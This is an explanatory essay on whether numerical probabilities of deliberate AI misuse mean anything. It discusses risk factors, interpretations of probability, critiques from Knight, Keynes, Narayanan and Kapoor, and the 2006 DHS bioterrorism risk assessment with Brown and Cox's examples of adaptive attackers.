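# Whether numerical probabilities of deliberate AI misuse mean anything

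## What a probability of misuse would measure

Misuse of an AI model is the deliberate use of the model to cause harm, as distinct from a malfunction or an accident. Criminals can use a model to write fraudulent emails or search a company's network for security holes, and a would-be terrorist could ask one for help with a pathogen. Developers and regulators want to know how likely such harm is, and safety engineers usually answer that kind of question with a number, such as 1% a year. People disagree about whether the number means anything when the harm starts with somebody's decision. Critics hold that nobody can know the probability of an unprecedented attack, and that a precise figure misleads readers. Defenders reply that regulators need figures, and that anyone who releases a model or holds it back has already assumed some probability of misuse.

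Engineers' probabilities work well for things like valves. If a plant runs 10,000 valves of one type and 20 stick in a year, the failure rate is 0.2% a year. The same valves will probably fail at about that rate next year, and a new inspection schedule won't make them fail somewhere else instead. By contrast, a person who attacks a water company has picked the target, the method and the day, may have dropped the plan twice before, and may never try again. The statistician Singpurwalla (2008) drew the same contrast in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, written for a US government review of bioterrorism estimates. Valve failures are repeatable, so analysts can calculate a rate from the data. Terrorist attacks do not form a population of that kind, so their probabilities have to come from expert judgment. Singpurwalla still wanted probabilities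 for terrorism, but he thought they were of a different sort.

### Risk and its four factors

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm, and EU law uses nearly the same words. A common way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a certainty of 100 deaths have the same expected harm, but a health ministry would prepare for them differently. In its glossary, the Society for Risk Analysis (2018) lists expected loss as one of several descriptions of risk and cautions that it informs decisions about large populations but not much else.

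For misuse, the likelihood half needs further splitting. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, build their misuse estimates from four factors:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In a hypothetical case, 200 criminals each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 20 successes and $10 million in losses a year. If an AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, successes rise to 60 and losses to $30 million. Analysts would attribute the extra $20 million to the model.

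The chance that an attack succeeds usually depends on several steps, all of which must work. An intruder has to get into the network, move around inside it, reach something valuable and do the damage. Probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear and aviation engineers use, gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps worked, then multiplies these probabilities. Four steps at 50% each give a little over 6%. If an AI model raises every step to 80%, the whole attack succeeds 41% of the time, so modest help at each step can greatly change the result. Having alternative ways to complete a step raises the attacker's chance of completing it. With a 30% chance of getting in by a deceptive email and an independent 20% chance through a software flaw, the chance of getting in by at least one of them is 44%.

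Some parts of this estimate depend mainly on the AI model and others mainly on what people want. The chance of success depends most directly on the model and the victim's defences. Researchers can measure part of the model's effect by comparing how well people do a task with and without it; the difference is called uplift. The number of actors depends mostly on how many people want to do this and think it worth the risk of prison, though people who lacked the skill may join in once a model supplies it. Murray and colleagues treated actors and attempts separately because a model can both give more people an incentive to attack and let each attacker work faster. Attempts per actor depend on both the model and intent, since a program can write ten thousand emails overnight, but only if someone wants to target that many people. Harm per success depends heavily on the attacker's aim, because a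 thief can stop once the ransom arrives, while someone who wants deaths has no such reason to stop. A model may also help a thief extract a larger ransom.

SaferAI's companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), estimated the effect of AI on nine kinds of cyberattack. It found that all four factors contributed to the increase in risk and that none played the key role. This suggests that the model affects more than the success rate, so an analyst can't just test the model and treat intent as a constant.

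The factors also affect one another. A higher chance of success attracts more attackers, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge in the methodology paper but leave out of their calculations. In the invented example, if the higher success rate attracts another 100 criminals, losses come to $45 million instead of $30 million. A third of that total would come from more people deciding to attack, which no test of the model would reveal.

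The result so far is an amount of harm per year. A "probability of misuse" is normally the chance of at least one successful attack in the period, and it comes from the first three factors. With *n* independent attempts a year, each with chance *p* of success, it equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Very different situations can give the same probability. Ten attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, give about 1% a year, and so does one attempt every fifty years with a 50% chance. If a new model made every attempt succeed, the annual risk would rise from 1% to a certainty in the first case, but only to 2% in the second. Predicting how a better model would change the risk therefore requires the separate factors as well as the combined probability.

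### Frequency and degree of belief

Even with the factors spelled out, "1% a year" can mean two things. One is a frequency, the fraction of times an event would happen if the same situation were repeated endlessly. The Society for Risk Analysis includes the word "hypothetically" in its definition. The repetition is only slightly hypothetical for valves, since 10,000 valves come close to 10,000 repetitions. It is much more hypothetical for misuse, because we have to imagine next year happening over and over, with the same models on the market, the same defences and the same angry or greedy people, and an attack occurring in one run out of every hundred.

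Nobody can rerun a year, so analysts use a reference class, a set of past cases they consider similar enough. The choice of class can change the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates this with one man's chance of living to 80, which differs depending on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or male non-smokers. An analyst who wants the yearly rate of biological attacks could count every year since 1945, only the years in which some group was known to be seeking pathogens, or only the years since capable AI models became public. The last class is the most relevant but contains very few years.

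Richard von Mises, who worked out the strictest version of the frequency view, held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, has "no meaning at all for us". By that standard, "a 1% chance of an attack next year" has no meaning either, and the critics of misuse estimates would be right. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, von Mises defined probability only for infinite sequences, so "probability of death" would be equally meaningless for a million people, or a billion. His standard would also rule out the probabilities in life insurance tables, so it gives no reason to single out estimates of misuse.

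The other reading treats a probability as a degree of belief, or how confident someone is that an event will happen. The event need not be repeatable. The Society for Risk Analysis gives two ways to make this precise. In the first, an analyst who says 1% is as unsure about the attack as about drawing the one red ball from an urn of a hundred. In the second, she would be equally willing to buy or sell, for $1, a ticket that pays $100 if the attack happens and nothing otherwise. Security analysts already talk this way. The IADC Lexicon's *Subjective Probability* illustrates a definition with analysts who put the chance of an attack within five years at 10%, based on what they know about terrorists' strategies and capabilities. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 2.1% a year.

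Degrees of belief are personal and can change. Two analysts can read the same reports and say 1% and 5%, and either may give a different number next month. Singpurwalla stresses this and notes that many people object to such numbers in public policy, where they expect some objectivity. But each analyst's numbers should be consistent with each other. An analyst might give 1% to "the first attack of the year comes from a lone actor", 2% to "it comes from a group", and only 2% to "one or the other". Someone could then sell her a ticket on each of the first two, paying $100 if it comes true, for $1 and $2, buy a $100 ticket on the third from her for $2, and keep a dollar whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and an analyst whose numbers obey the rules of probability is safe from it.

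Consistency is a weak requirement for degrees of belief, since a person who is 99% sure of an engineered plague by Christmas can be perfectly consistent. Degrees of belief also need to be checked against events, and the usual check is calibration. When a forecaster gives events a 10% probability, about one in ten of them should happen. So even someone who denies that a probability means a frequency needs frequencies to test it. The test requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which a forecaster of rare attacks collects slowly.

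Most published figures for AI misuse make sense only as degrees of belief. Murray and colleagues get theirs largely by asking specialists for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. A figure of 1% obtained this way measures what those specialists believed at the time, given the evidence they had.

### What "meaningful" could mean

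Numerical probabilities of misuse would be needed most for a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite an example from US aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they must add further safeguards. A company can apply these without a numerical estimate of the chance of an attack.

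Critics who call a probability of misuse meaningless may be making any of three separate complaints: that it has no definite content, that no one can estimate it better than by guessing, or that it doesn't improve decisions. The philosopher Wesley Salmon set similar tests for any theory of probability. The numbers should obey the mathematics of probability, people should in principle be able to find out what they are, and they should be of some use as a guide to life.

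Suppose a developer can add a filter that would halve the chance of criminals using its model to shut down a hospital network, which would cost $200 million. The company's analyst puts the chance at 1% over the next twelve months without the filter, and defines a shutdown as at least 24 hours without patient records. This estimate has a definite meaning, because an investigator could establish a year later whether a shutdown had happened. It is doubtful that the analyst can estimate the chance, because two equally well-informed colleagues put it at 0.2% and 5%, and no record would settle who is right. Yet the three may not need to agree. The filter prevents an expected loss of $200,000 on the lowest estimate and $5 million on the highest, so if it costs $50,000, the company should build it on any of the three estimates. If it costs $2 million, the decision depends on which analyst is right,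 and relying on the 1% figure would make the company's choice seem more certain than the evidence justifies.

An estimate can be accurate and still not affect any decision. An email provider, for example, may know to a tenth of a percentage point what share of people open fraudulent messages, but run the same filter whatever the figure is. And "a 1% risk of serious misuse" means little until someone specifies what counts as serious, over what period, and compared with what baseline. The baseline matters because some attackers would have succeeded without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) counts only the difference between harm with AI and harm without it, which can be far smaller than the total harm from attacks involving a model.

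A number might also be useful before it is accurate. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures at this stage. They published the figures anyway so that experts could find which factor they disagree on, which is hard to do when everyone has only used a word like "significant".

### Three test cases

The answers depend on the kind of attack. In phishing, for example, criminals send deceptive messages to get people to hand over money or passwords, and they now use AI models to write them. Anterola and colleagues cite 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024, with $16.6 billion in losses. Those totals cover every kind of internet crime and leave out whatever victims did not report, and a victim can seldom tell whether a model wrote the message. With so many attacks, the probability of at least one success in a year is practically 100%, so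 it is more useful to estimate how many more there will be because of AI.

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals have used it for years, but an AI-assisted attack that stops a power grid or a hospital system is much rarer, and the people capable of one choose their targets with some care. Murray and colleagues model ransomware and infrastructure disruption as separate scenarios, with more capable attackers in the second. Anyone estimating a probability for the two together has to draw on the record of each kind of attack and judge how much of it still applies.

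No lone actor has caused an epidemic with a model's help, so there are no past cases to count. Some analysts would call this deep uncertainty, meaning that nobody knows, or can agree on, how to model the risk or what probabilities to use. The absence of attacks is weak evidence, and Murray and colleagues note that it sets an upper bound on the rate. That bound is loose, because fifty years without an event rule out, at the customary 95% level, only rates above about 6% a year, and only if the years before capable AI resemble the years after it. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the expected-harm method they used for cybercrime to biological attacks, but did not give a number because the evidence was too thin to support one.

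## The argument that unprecedented attacks have no usable probability

Some critics go further than Anterola and colleagues and say that an attack unlike anything in the past has no usable probability at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. A probability is usable only if it rests on a record of similar cases or on a causal model that people have good reason to trust.
2. The gravest kinds of AI misuse have neither.
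3. Any figure for them therefore reflects the temperament of whoever produced it.
4. Presenting such a figure as knowledge misleads the people who rely on it.

Economists were arguing about records and calculable chances a century ago, and two computer scientists have recently made a similar case about AI catastrophe.

### Knight's factory and Keynes's war

The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. A gambler can work out the chance of rolling a six from the die itself. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting how many similar houses burned in past years. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there aren't enough similar decisions to count. Knight used "risk" for what the gambler and the insurer face and "uncertainty" for what the manufacturer faces. He thought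 it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that the manufacturer's judgment is correct.

An insurer that covers 10,000 houses, about 30 of which burn each year, can pool the risk, treating fire as a fixed cost and charging for it. Nobody can pool the risk of a single factory or a single epidemic in this way.

Knight also conceded that the gap between the insurer's figures and the manufacturer's was "a matter of degree only", since no two houses are quite alike and hardly any decision lacks all basis for comparison. He observed that business people express their own confidence as a fraction anyway. He saw "no difference for conduct" between measurable and unmeasurable chances for someone facing one isolated case, although he doubted that sensible people often treat a case as isolated. Both sides in a dispute over releasing one AI model could therefore cite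 him.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) used the prospect of a European war as an example, which is closer to misuse because it depended on what people would decide. He saw no scientific basis for "any calculable probability whatever" for this or for the price of copper twenty years ahead. But he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain, and the weather moderately so. He also noticed that people have to act anyway, and that they do so as if they had multiplied each prospect by its probability and added up the results.

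Keynes had earlier argued that people can't even rank some probabilities. The philosopher Broad (1922) explained in a review that, on Keynes's view, probabilities run from certain falsehood to certain truth along many routes, and people can directly compare only those on the same route. Keynes thought that when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella may have no rational way to say that rain is more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not.

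An analyst of misuse can be in the same position. She may be unable to say whether an AI-assisted epidemic or an AI-assisted attack on a national power grid is more likely next year, because her evidence about the epidemic comes from laboratory tests and her evidence about the grid comes from reports of break-ins. She can still be confident that each becomes more likely if the developer removes a safeguard against it. That is enough for a developer to decide whether to keep an inexpensive safeguard, but not to choose between two safeguards if it can keep only one.

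### Randomness and ignorance

Keynes did not count roulette as uncertain, although nobody knows where the ball will land. People can fail to know what will happen because of randomness or because of ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the difference with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, and she is also ignorant of what is on the three hidden sides. The chance of a star could be as low as one in six, if the hidden sides are all blank, or as high as four in six, if they all have stars. She might reasonably guess one in three, since a third of the sides she has seen have a star. Someone who had seen all six sides and counted two stars would also say one in three, but would know far more about the die.

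Risk analysts call uncertainty from randomness "aleatory" and uncertainty from ignorance "epistemic". Lohn thinks ordinary probability suits questions where randomness dominates, but that ignorance is the much larger source of uncertainty about new catastrophic risks from AI. He proposes that experts also state how strong the evidence is for and against the event.

Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, grade uncertainty by how much analysts know, from complete knowledge, which nobody attains, down to total ignorance. Their levels apply to misuse roughly as follows:

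| Level | What analysts know | Example from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical uncertainty | The possible outcomes and how often each occurs | The share of people who open a fraudulent email |
| Scenario uncertainty | The range of outcomes, but not what produces them well enough to say how likely each is | How many criminals would start attacking hospitals if a model supplied the skill |
| Recognised ignorance | That something matters, but not how it works | What a lone attacker could attempt with a model several generations ahead |
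| Total ignorance | Not even that they are missing something | None, because nobody could name one |

In this scheme, probabilities belong in the first row. Research can move a question up the table, but Walker and colleagues warn that it can also reveal unsuspected complications. They also list human behaviour among the kinds of variation that research may never remove. Experiments can measure how much a model helps a novice, but they can't establish whether a particular person will carry out a plan. Behaviour is easier to predict across large numbers of people, so insurers can price burglary cover without knowing who the burglars will be.

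The term "deep uncertainty" covers roughly the middle of the table. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study from the research institute RAND, also applies the term where the parties to a decision can't agree how to value the outcomes. Lempert and his colleagues see no way to know the likelihood of the events that will shape the distant future. They argue that asking specialists doesn't solve the problem, because specialists consistently underestimate how often they will be surprised.

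But Lempert and colleagues were writing about policy over many decades, with climate change as a leading example. Their objection has less force for a regulator asking about misuse over the next twelve months, who is dealing mostly with models that already exist, or soon will, and with defences that will not change much in that time. They also accept probabilities in some cases, such as engineering problems with measured failure rates, or the end of an analysis when only a few uncertainties remain. Even then, they would have the analyst check how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion.

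Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, proposed replacing probability with uncertainty in the definition of risk in *On how to define, understand and describe risk* (2010). He argued that analysts who go straight to probabilities can easily overlook important things they don't know. Suppose two attacks would each kill 1,000 people and an analyst gives each a 1% chance. If risk is just probability combined with severity, the two risks are the same, even if one figure comes from thousands of incidents and the other from a conversation between three specialists. Under Aven's definition the risks differ, because there is more uncertainty about the second attack.

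This proposal still leaves room for numerical probabilities. In a related paper, Aven (2010) made uncertainty about future events and their consequences the overall concept, and included both frequencies and subjective probabilities under it. An analyst who follows Aven can still assign a probability of 1%, but she can't treat that number as a full description of the uncertainty.

### Three routes to a probability of catastrophe

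In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor considered whether a forecaster could use past cases, theory or personal judgment to convince a sceptic of any particular probability that AI will cause human extinction. They concluded that none of the three works.

Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a set of similar events, and the estimate is only as good as the resemblance between those events and the one being predicted. Coin tosses resemble each other almost perfectly. For car accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, estimates might differ by 20% depending on which records an insurer uses, which is close enough to sell insurance. It is harder to find a close reference class for political events, and harder still for extinction by AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the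 industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids to show that theory can sometimes replace a record of past events. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests and some physics then give the size at which the dust from an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for technological progress and government policy.

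That leaves judgment, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them said 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid people for persuading others.

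Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that past success can show which forecaster to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better one ahead on a common scoring rule. The figure is so high largely because the two forecasters in their comparison answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. Even that is more settled questions than forecasters of man-made epidemics will have for a very long time.

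Several of these points are weaker against misuse. Anyone can check after a year whether criminals shut down a hospital network, whereas nobody could score a forecast of human extinction afterwards. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal contrasts terrorism, which has caused enough deaths for analysts to fit a trend, with AI, which hasn't. Misuse has a partial reference class, because analysts can look up what attackers have tried and how often they failed, but have little record of what attackers do with very capable models.

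Narayanan and Kapoor's point about justification applies fully to misuse. They argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials must be able to explain any probability they act on. Their example is a restriction on releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter. Governments might consider the same restriction to prevent misuse, and the companies and researchers affected could fairly ask where the probability came from.

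Narayanan and Kapoor call their argument empirical. They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they accept that estimates of AI catastrophe could improve, though they don't expect them to. The four-step argument therefore goes further than theirs if its conclusion is that no unprecedented event can ever have a usable probability.

### How new is a new attack?

Every event is unprecedented if someone describes it in enough detail. Each ransomware attack is the first on that hospital, with that version of the software, in that week. Insurers still cover such attacks because they ignore most of these details. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on a possible Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015. Tetlock pointed out that an exit would also be a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and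 a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. An epidemic started by a lone attacker with a model's help would also be new, but people have tried to use disease as a weapon before.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant this, and so did Knight. A critic therefore can't use novelty alone to show that the gravest misuse lacks a record, and has to show that the available records are too remote from the event. A practical way to check is to change the reference class and see how much the estimate changes. A 20% change will rarely matter. In the earlier hospital example, the highest estimate was 25 times the lowest, which made no difference to the decision about a $50,000 filter but determined the decision about a $2 million one.

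Critics also tend to ask for a record of the whole attack, but records of its parts may exist, and one well-understood step can set an upper limit on the probability of the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty groups that tried to obtain a dangerous pathogen succeeded. A group can't complete the attack without the pathogen, so its chance of completing the attack is at most 5%, however little anyone knows about the later steps.

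The limit holds only while the historical record still applies. If an AI model makes pathogens easier to obtain, the 5% will be too low, and analysts would have to adjust it using experiments on uplift. There is also no lower limit. If the chance of succeeding at one later step could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the final figure is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, even when analysts know the probability of every other step exactly. Analysts may also have missed a route. Narayanan and Kapoor note that no model can supply the probability that the model itself is wrong, so somebody has to guess that probability.

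Another reply rejects the demand for a record, since a degree of belief doesn't need a frequency behind it. This is a good answer to the charge that the figure is meaningless, but it doesn't show that the figure is usable. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a subjective estimate still needs a basis in past cases or theory, and calling it subjective only lets the forecaster avoid explaining that basis. Defenders can add that decision-makers have to rely on somebody's degree of belief anyway, but that is a separate dispute about decisions.

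### Temperament and false precision

The tournament results give some support to the claim that these figures reflect temperament. Narayanan and Kapoor think the numbers mostly show how much different groups worry about AI. Lohn cites a later study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics at 0.1%.

The groups did have reasons, however. According to Lohn, the concerned participants gave weight to long theoretical arguments and to cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct. The sceptics expected sweeping changes to come slowly and doubted that such arguments were useful. This is partly a disagreement about what counts as evidence, so "temperament" is too dismissive a word for it. Still, a minister who sees only the 25% can't tell whether it reflects a view of the evidence or a temperament. Lempert and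 colleagues add that such gaps can also arise because people with a stake in a policy will choose the probabilities that favour it.

An estimate that reflected only the forecaster's temperament would not change with new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this is largely true of extinction estimates, because so little evidence bears on the question. Evidence about misuse arrives more often, through incident reports and trials that compare novices with and without a model. Suppose two analysts put the yearly chance of some attack at 0.2% and 5%, and a trial then shows that a new model greatly helps beginners. If both triple their estimates, to 0.6% and 15%, they still differ by a factor of 25, but they agree on how much the model raised the risk. That agreement may be more useful to a regulator than either estimate.

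Whether a probability misleads depends on the explanation that comes with it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each forecast, not to stop publishing. Knight's account of judgment supports this approach, since he thought people form an estimate, separately judge how good it is, and act on both. For example, a forecaster could write "about 1%, from four specialists who ranged from 0.1% to 10% and had no past cases to go on", which readers would be unlikely to mistake for a measurement.

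Doubting the numbers also doesn't settle what a government should do. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions are unnecessary. Their defence is that whoever wants to limit freedom carries the burden of proof. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks companies should prove a product safe before selling it would put the burden on the developer.

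### Where a single number stops being defensible

A single probability estimate cannot be defended when equally reasonable reference classes or models give estimates so different that they would lead to opposite decisions. An attack's severity and novelty matter only to the extent that they increase the difference between those estimates.

The argument that unprecedented attacks have no usable probability doesn't apply to phishing, because criminals send so many fraudulent messages that analysts can count how often they succeed. These counts are useful even though every message involves somebody's choice. Lohn says much the same of cyber intrusions in general, which are common enough for statistics and follow sequences of events that analysts can trace, though much remains unknown about attackers' motives and new methods. Analysts have a harder time estimating how much phishing would not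 have happened without AI.

Records of ordinary ransomware cover only some of the steps in an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a power grid or a hospital system. Analysts can estimate the probability of such an attack from its steps, but the estimate will have a wide range. That is precise enough to justify a safeguard that is worth buying at every probability in the range. But if a rule forbids releasing any model with a yearly probability above 1%, the evidence can't show whether a model is over the limit.

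The critics are nearly right about an epidemic started by a lone attacker with a model's help. People have tried to use disease as a weapon, but there is no record of an epidemic of this kind, and at least one essential part of the estimate, how much a very capable model would help, changes with each new model. An analyst can still defend an upper limit if she says which records it comes from and why they still apply. She can also defend the claim that a given safeguard lowers the probability, or that a new model raises it. But she can't show that 1% a year is a better estimate than 0.01%, and that difference could determine whether a regulator allows a release.

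## The argument that an intelligent attacker defeats the estimate

The argument from novelty doesn't apply to phishing, because analysts can count past attacks. But even a frequent attack can lack a stable probability if the attackers react to defences. Suppose 3% of the fraudulent emails that reach a bank's customers succeed, and the bank buys a filter that would have stopped two thirds of last year's successes. Based on that record, the rate should fall to 1%. But the criminals will notice that fewer people are paying. Some will reword their messages until they get through, and others will start telephoning. An adaptive attacker is one who observes defences and changes plan in response. Critics argue that the methods engineers use for parts such as valves, which don't adapt, fail against people, however long the record of attacks.

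Risk analysts fought over this question in the case of bioterrorism, years before anyone could ask an AI model for help with an attack.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

A 2004 presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats regularly. In its first assessment, in 2006, DHS ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths expected from their use. It used probabilistic risk assessment, a method it took from studies of nuclear reactors.

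The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* (2008), part of a review that the department had requested, describes the calculation. It divided an attack into 17 stages, each with several possible outcomes. The attackers picked one of four attack frequencies, one of eight kinds of target and one of the 28 agents. They then had to obtain, prepare and deliver the agent, and the authorities had several chances to stop them. Specialists supplied a probability for every outcome through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting numerical judgments. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path and used the result to weight the deaths at the end of that path. The full calculation for a single agent needed more than 5,000 probabilities.

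The department therefore treated a terrorist's choice of target like a stuck valve in a reactor study. The National Research Council's reviewers objected that probabilities for such choices should be "outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". An input is a number the analyst supplies before the calculation starts. To get the probability as an output, she would work out which attack the terrorists would choose, given what they want, know and can do. In the reviewers' example, new findings about how well an agent works as a weapon would change the department's estimate of deaths but not its probability that terrorists choose that agent. The reviewers also thought that any detected attack, even a failed one, would change so many of the probabilities that the department would have to estimate them again.

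The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected it. Five members of the council's committee repeated the criticism in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the department's method before September 11, 2001. The experts would have given one small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing aeroplanes. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

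The comparison is weaker than it looks, because any attack has a tiny probability if an analyst describes it in enough detail. She can correct for this by adding up the probabilities of many similar attacks, as the department did for each agent. But al-Qaeda chose its target and weapon for the damage they would cause, and the department's probabilities could reflect that kind of reasoning only if the specialists had already thought of it.

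DHS (2008) replied that intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their numbers, and that the probabilities therefore already allowed for an intelligent attacker. By its account, a committee member, Stephen Pollock, agreed at a 2007 meeting that an analyst could do this. This is a fair answer to the charge that the department ignored what terrorists want, but it doesn't address the reviewers' example, because a probability that reflected the attackers' aims on the day of the interview won't change when the attackers learn something new.

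Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) offered a fuller defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Bennett had managed the assessment for the department. Ezell and colleagues treated the probability of an attack as a degree of belief. The analyst should estimate it from present defences and terrorists' present aims and abilities, then revise it whenever the government adds a defence. They saw "no fundamental difference" between this and what engineers do, but admitted that it is next to impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence. They therefore suggested showing officials the old and new estimates side by side.

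### Rankings that change the attacker's choice

Gerald Brown, another member of the review committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox answered with small invented examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In one, specialists rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He carries out the third attack, because the government has probably prepared for the top two and the bottom two will probably fail. The ranking is self-defeating, since the attacks at the top now have no chance of happening.

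Another attacker doesn't know which attack would work, so he copies whichever one the specialists rank as most likely to succeed. This makes their ranking self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The specialists might have produced the same ranking with the same care in both cases, but whether it was right depended on how the attacker used it.

Both attackers need to know the ranking, and the department classified its results. But a government can't easily hide which vaccines it is buying for a whole country. A forecaster who does publish can sometimes allow for her readers' reactions. If the chance of an attack is 10% minus half the figure she publishes, she can publish 6.7% and be right. That won't work against the attacker who always picks the third attack on the list, since no ranking can put his choice first.

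### Two attacks and one budget

Brown and Cox's main example doesn't require the attacker to know anything about the defender's analysis. He can attempt plan A or plan B, but not both. Everyone agrees that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. Without any protection, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths to 100,000 if that plan succeeds, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 whichever plan succeeds. The attacker wants only to succeed, so he picks the plan with the better chance.

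An analyst using the traditional method would predict plan B with certainty and spend the whole budget defending against it. This would save 60% of 900,000 lives, or 540,000. Splitting the budget would save 60% of 800,000, or 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, but can't do the same for A. There is a 60% chance he learns that B will work, in which case he carries it out. Otherwise he tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives. Splitting the budget saves 480,000 from B and another 96,000 from A (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000), or 576,000 in total. The defender should now split the budget, even though A and B are as likely to work as they were before.

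Brown and Cox assume that an attacker who can test both plans uses A if it will work, which has a probability of 30%. He uses B only if A won't work and B will, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. In the remaining 28% of cases he gives up. Brown and Cox give the probabilities of attack for all three situations, and the number of lives saved follows from their assumptions.

| What the attacker can test first | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Lives saved by defending only against B | Lives saved by splitting the budget |
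|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Both plans | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

The last row also depends on which plan the attacker prefers when both would work. If he preferred B, the probabilities would be 0.12 and 0.6. His research matters only if it can change his choice. Brown and Cox also describe a case in which research could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80% and A's to 25% or 35%. He would choose B whatever he learned, so the traditional analysis would be correct.

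Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans, because the attacker sometimes gives up. By their own figures, only the chance of an attack is lowest then. An attacker who can test both plans attacks 72% of the time and always succeeds, while one who can test neither always attacks but succeeds only 60% of the time, so fewer people die in the second case.

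An analyst who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can handle this example by also giving a probability to whether the attacker can test B. If that probability is zero, splitting the budget saves 480,000 lives, and if it is one, 576,000. Defending only against B saves 540,000 either way, so splitting is better if she thinks the probability is above 62.5%. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a reply to a letter from Ezell, Brown and Cox (2011) objected that analysts can't take account of what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than they do. The analyst can't reproduce the attacker's own probabilities, but to choose a defence she only has to judge whether the chance that he can test B is above or below 62.5%. If her evidence allows anything from 20% to 90%, she again faces the problem of a range that supports opposite decisions.

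### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

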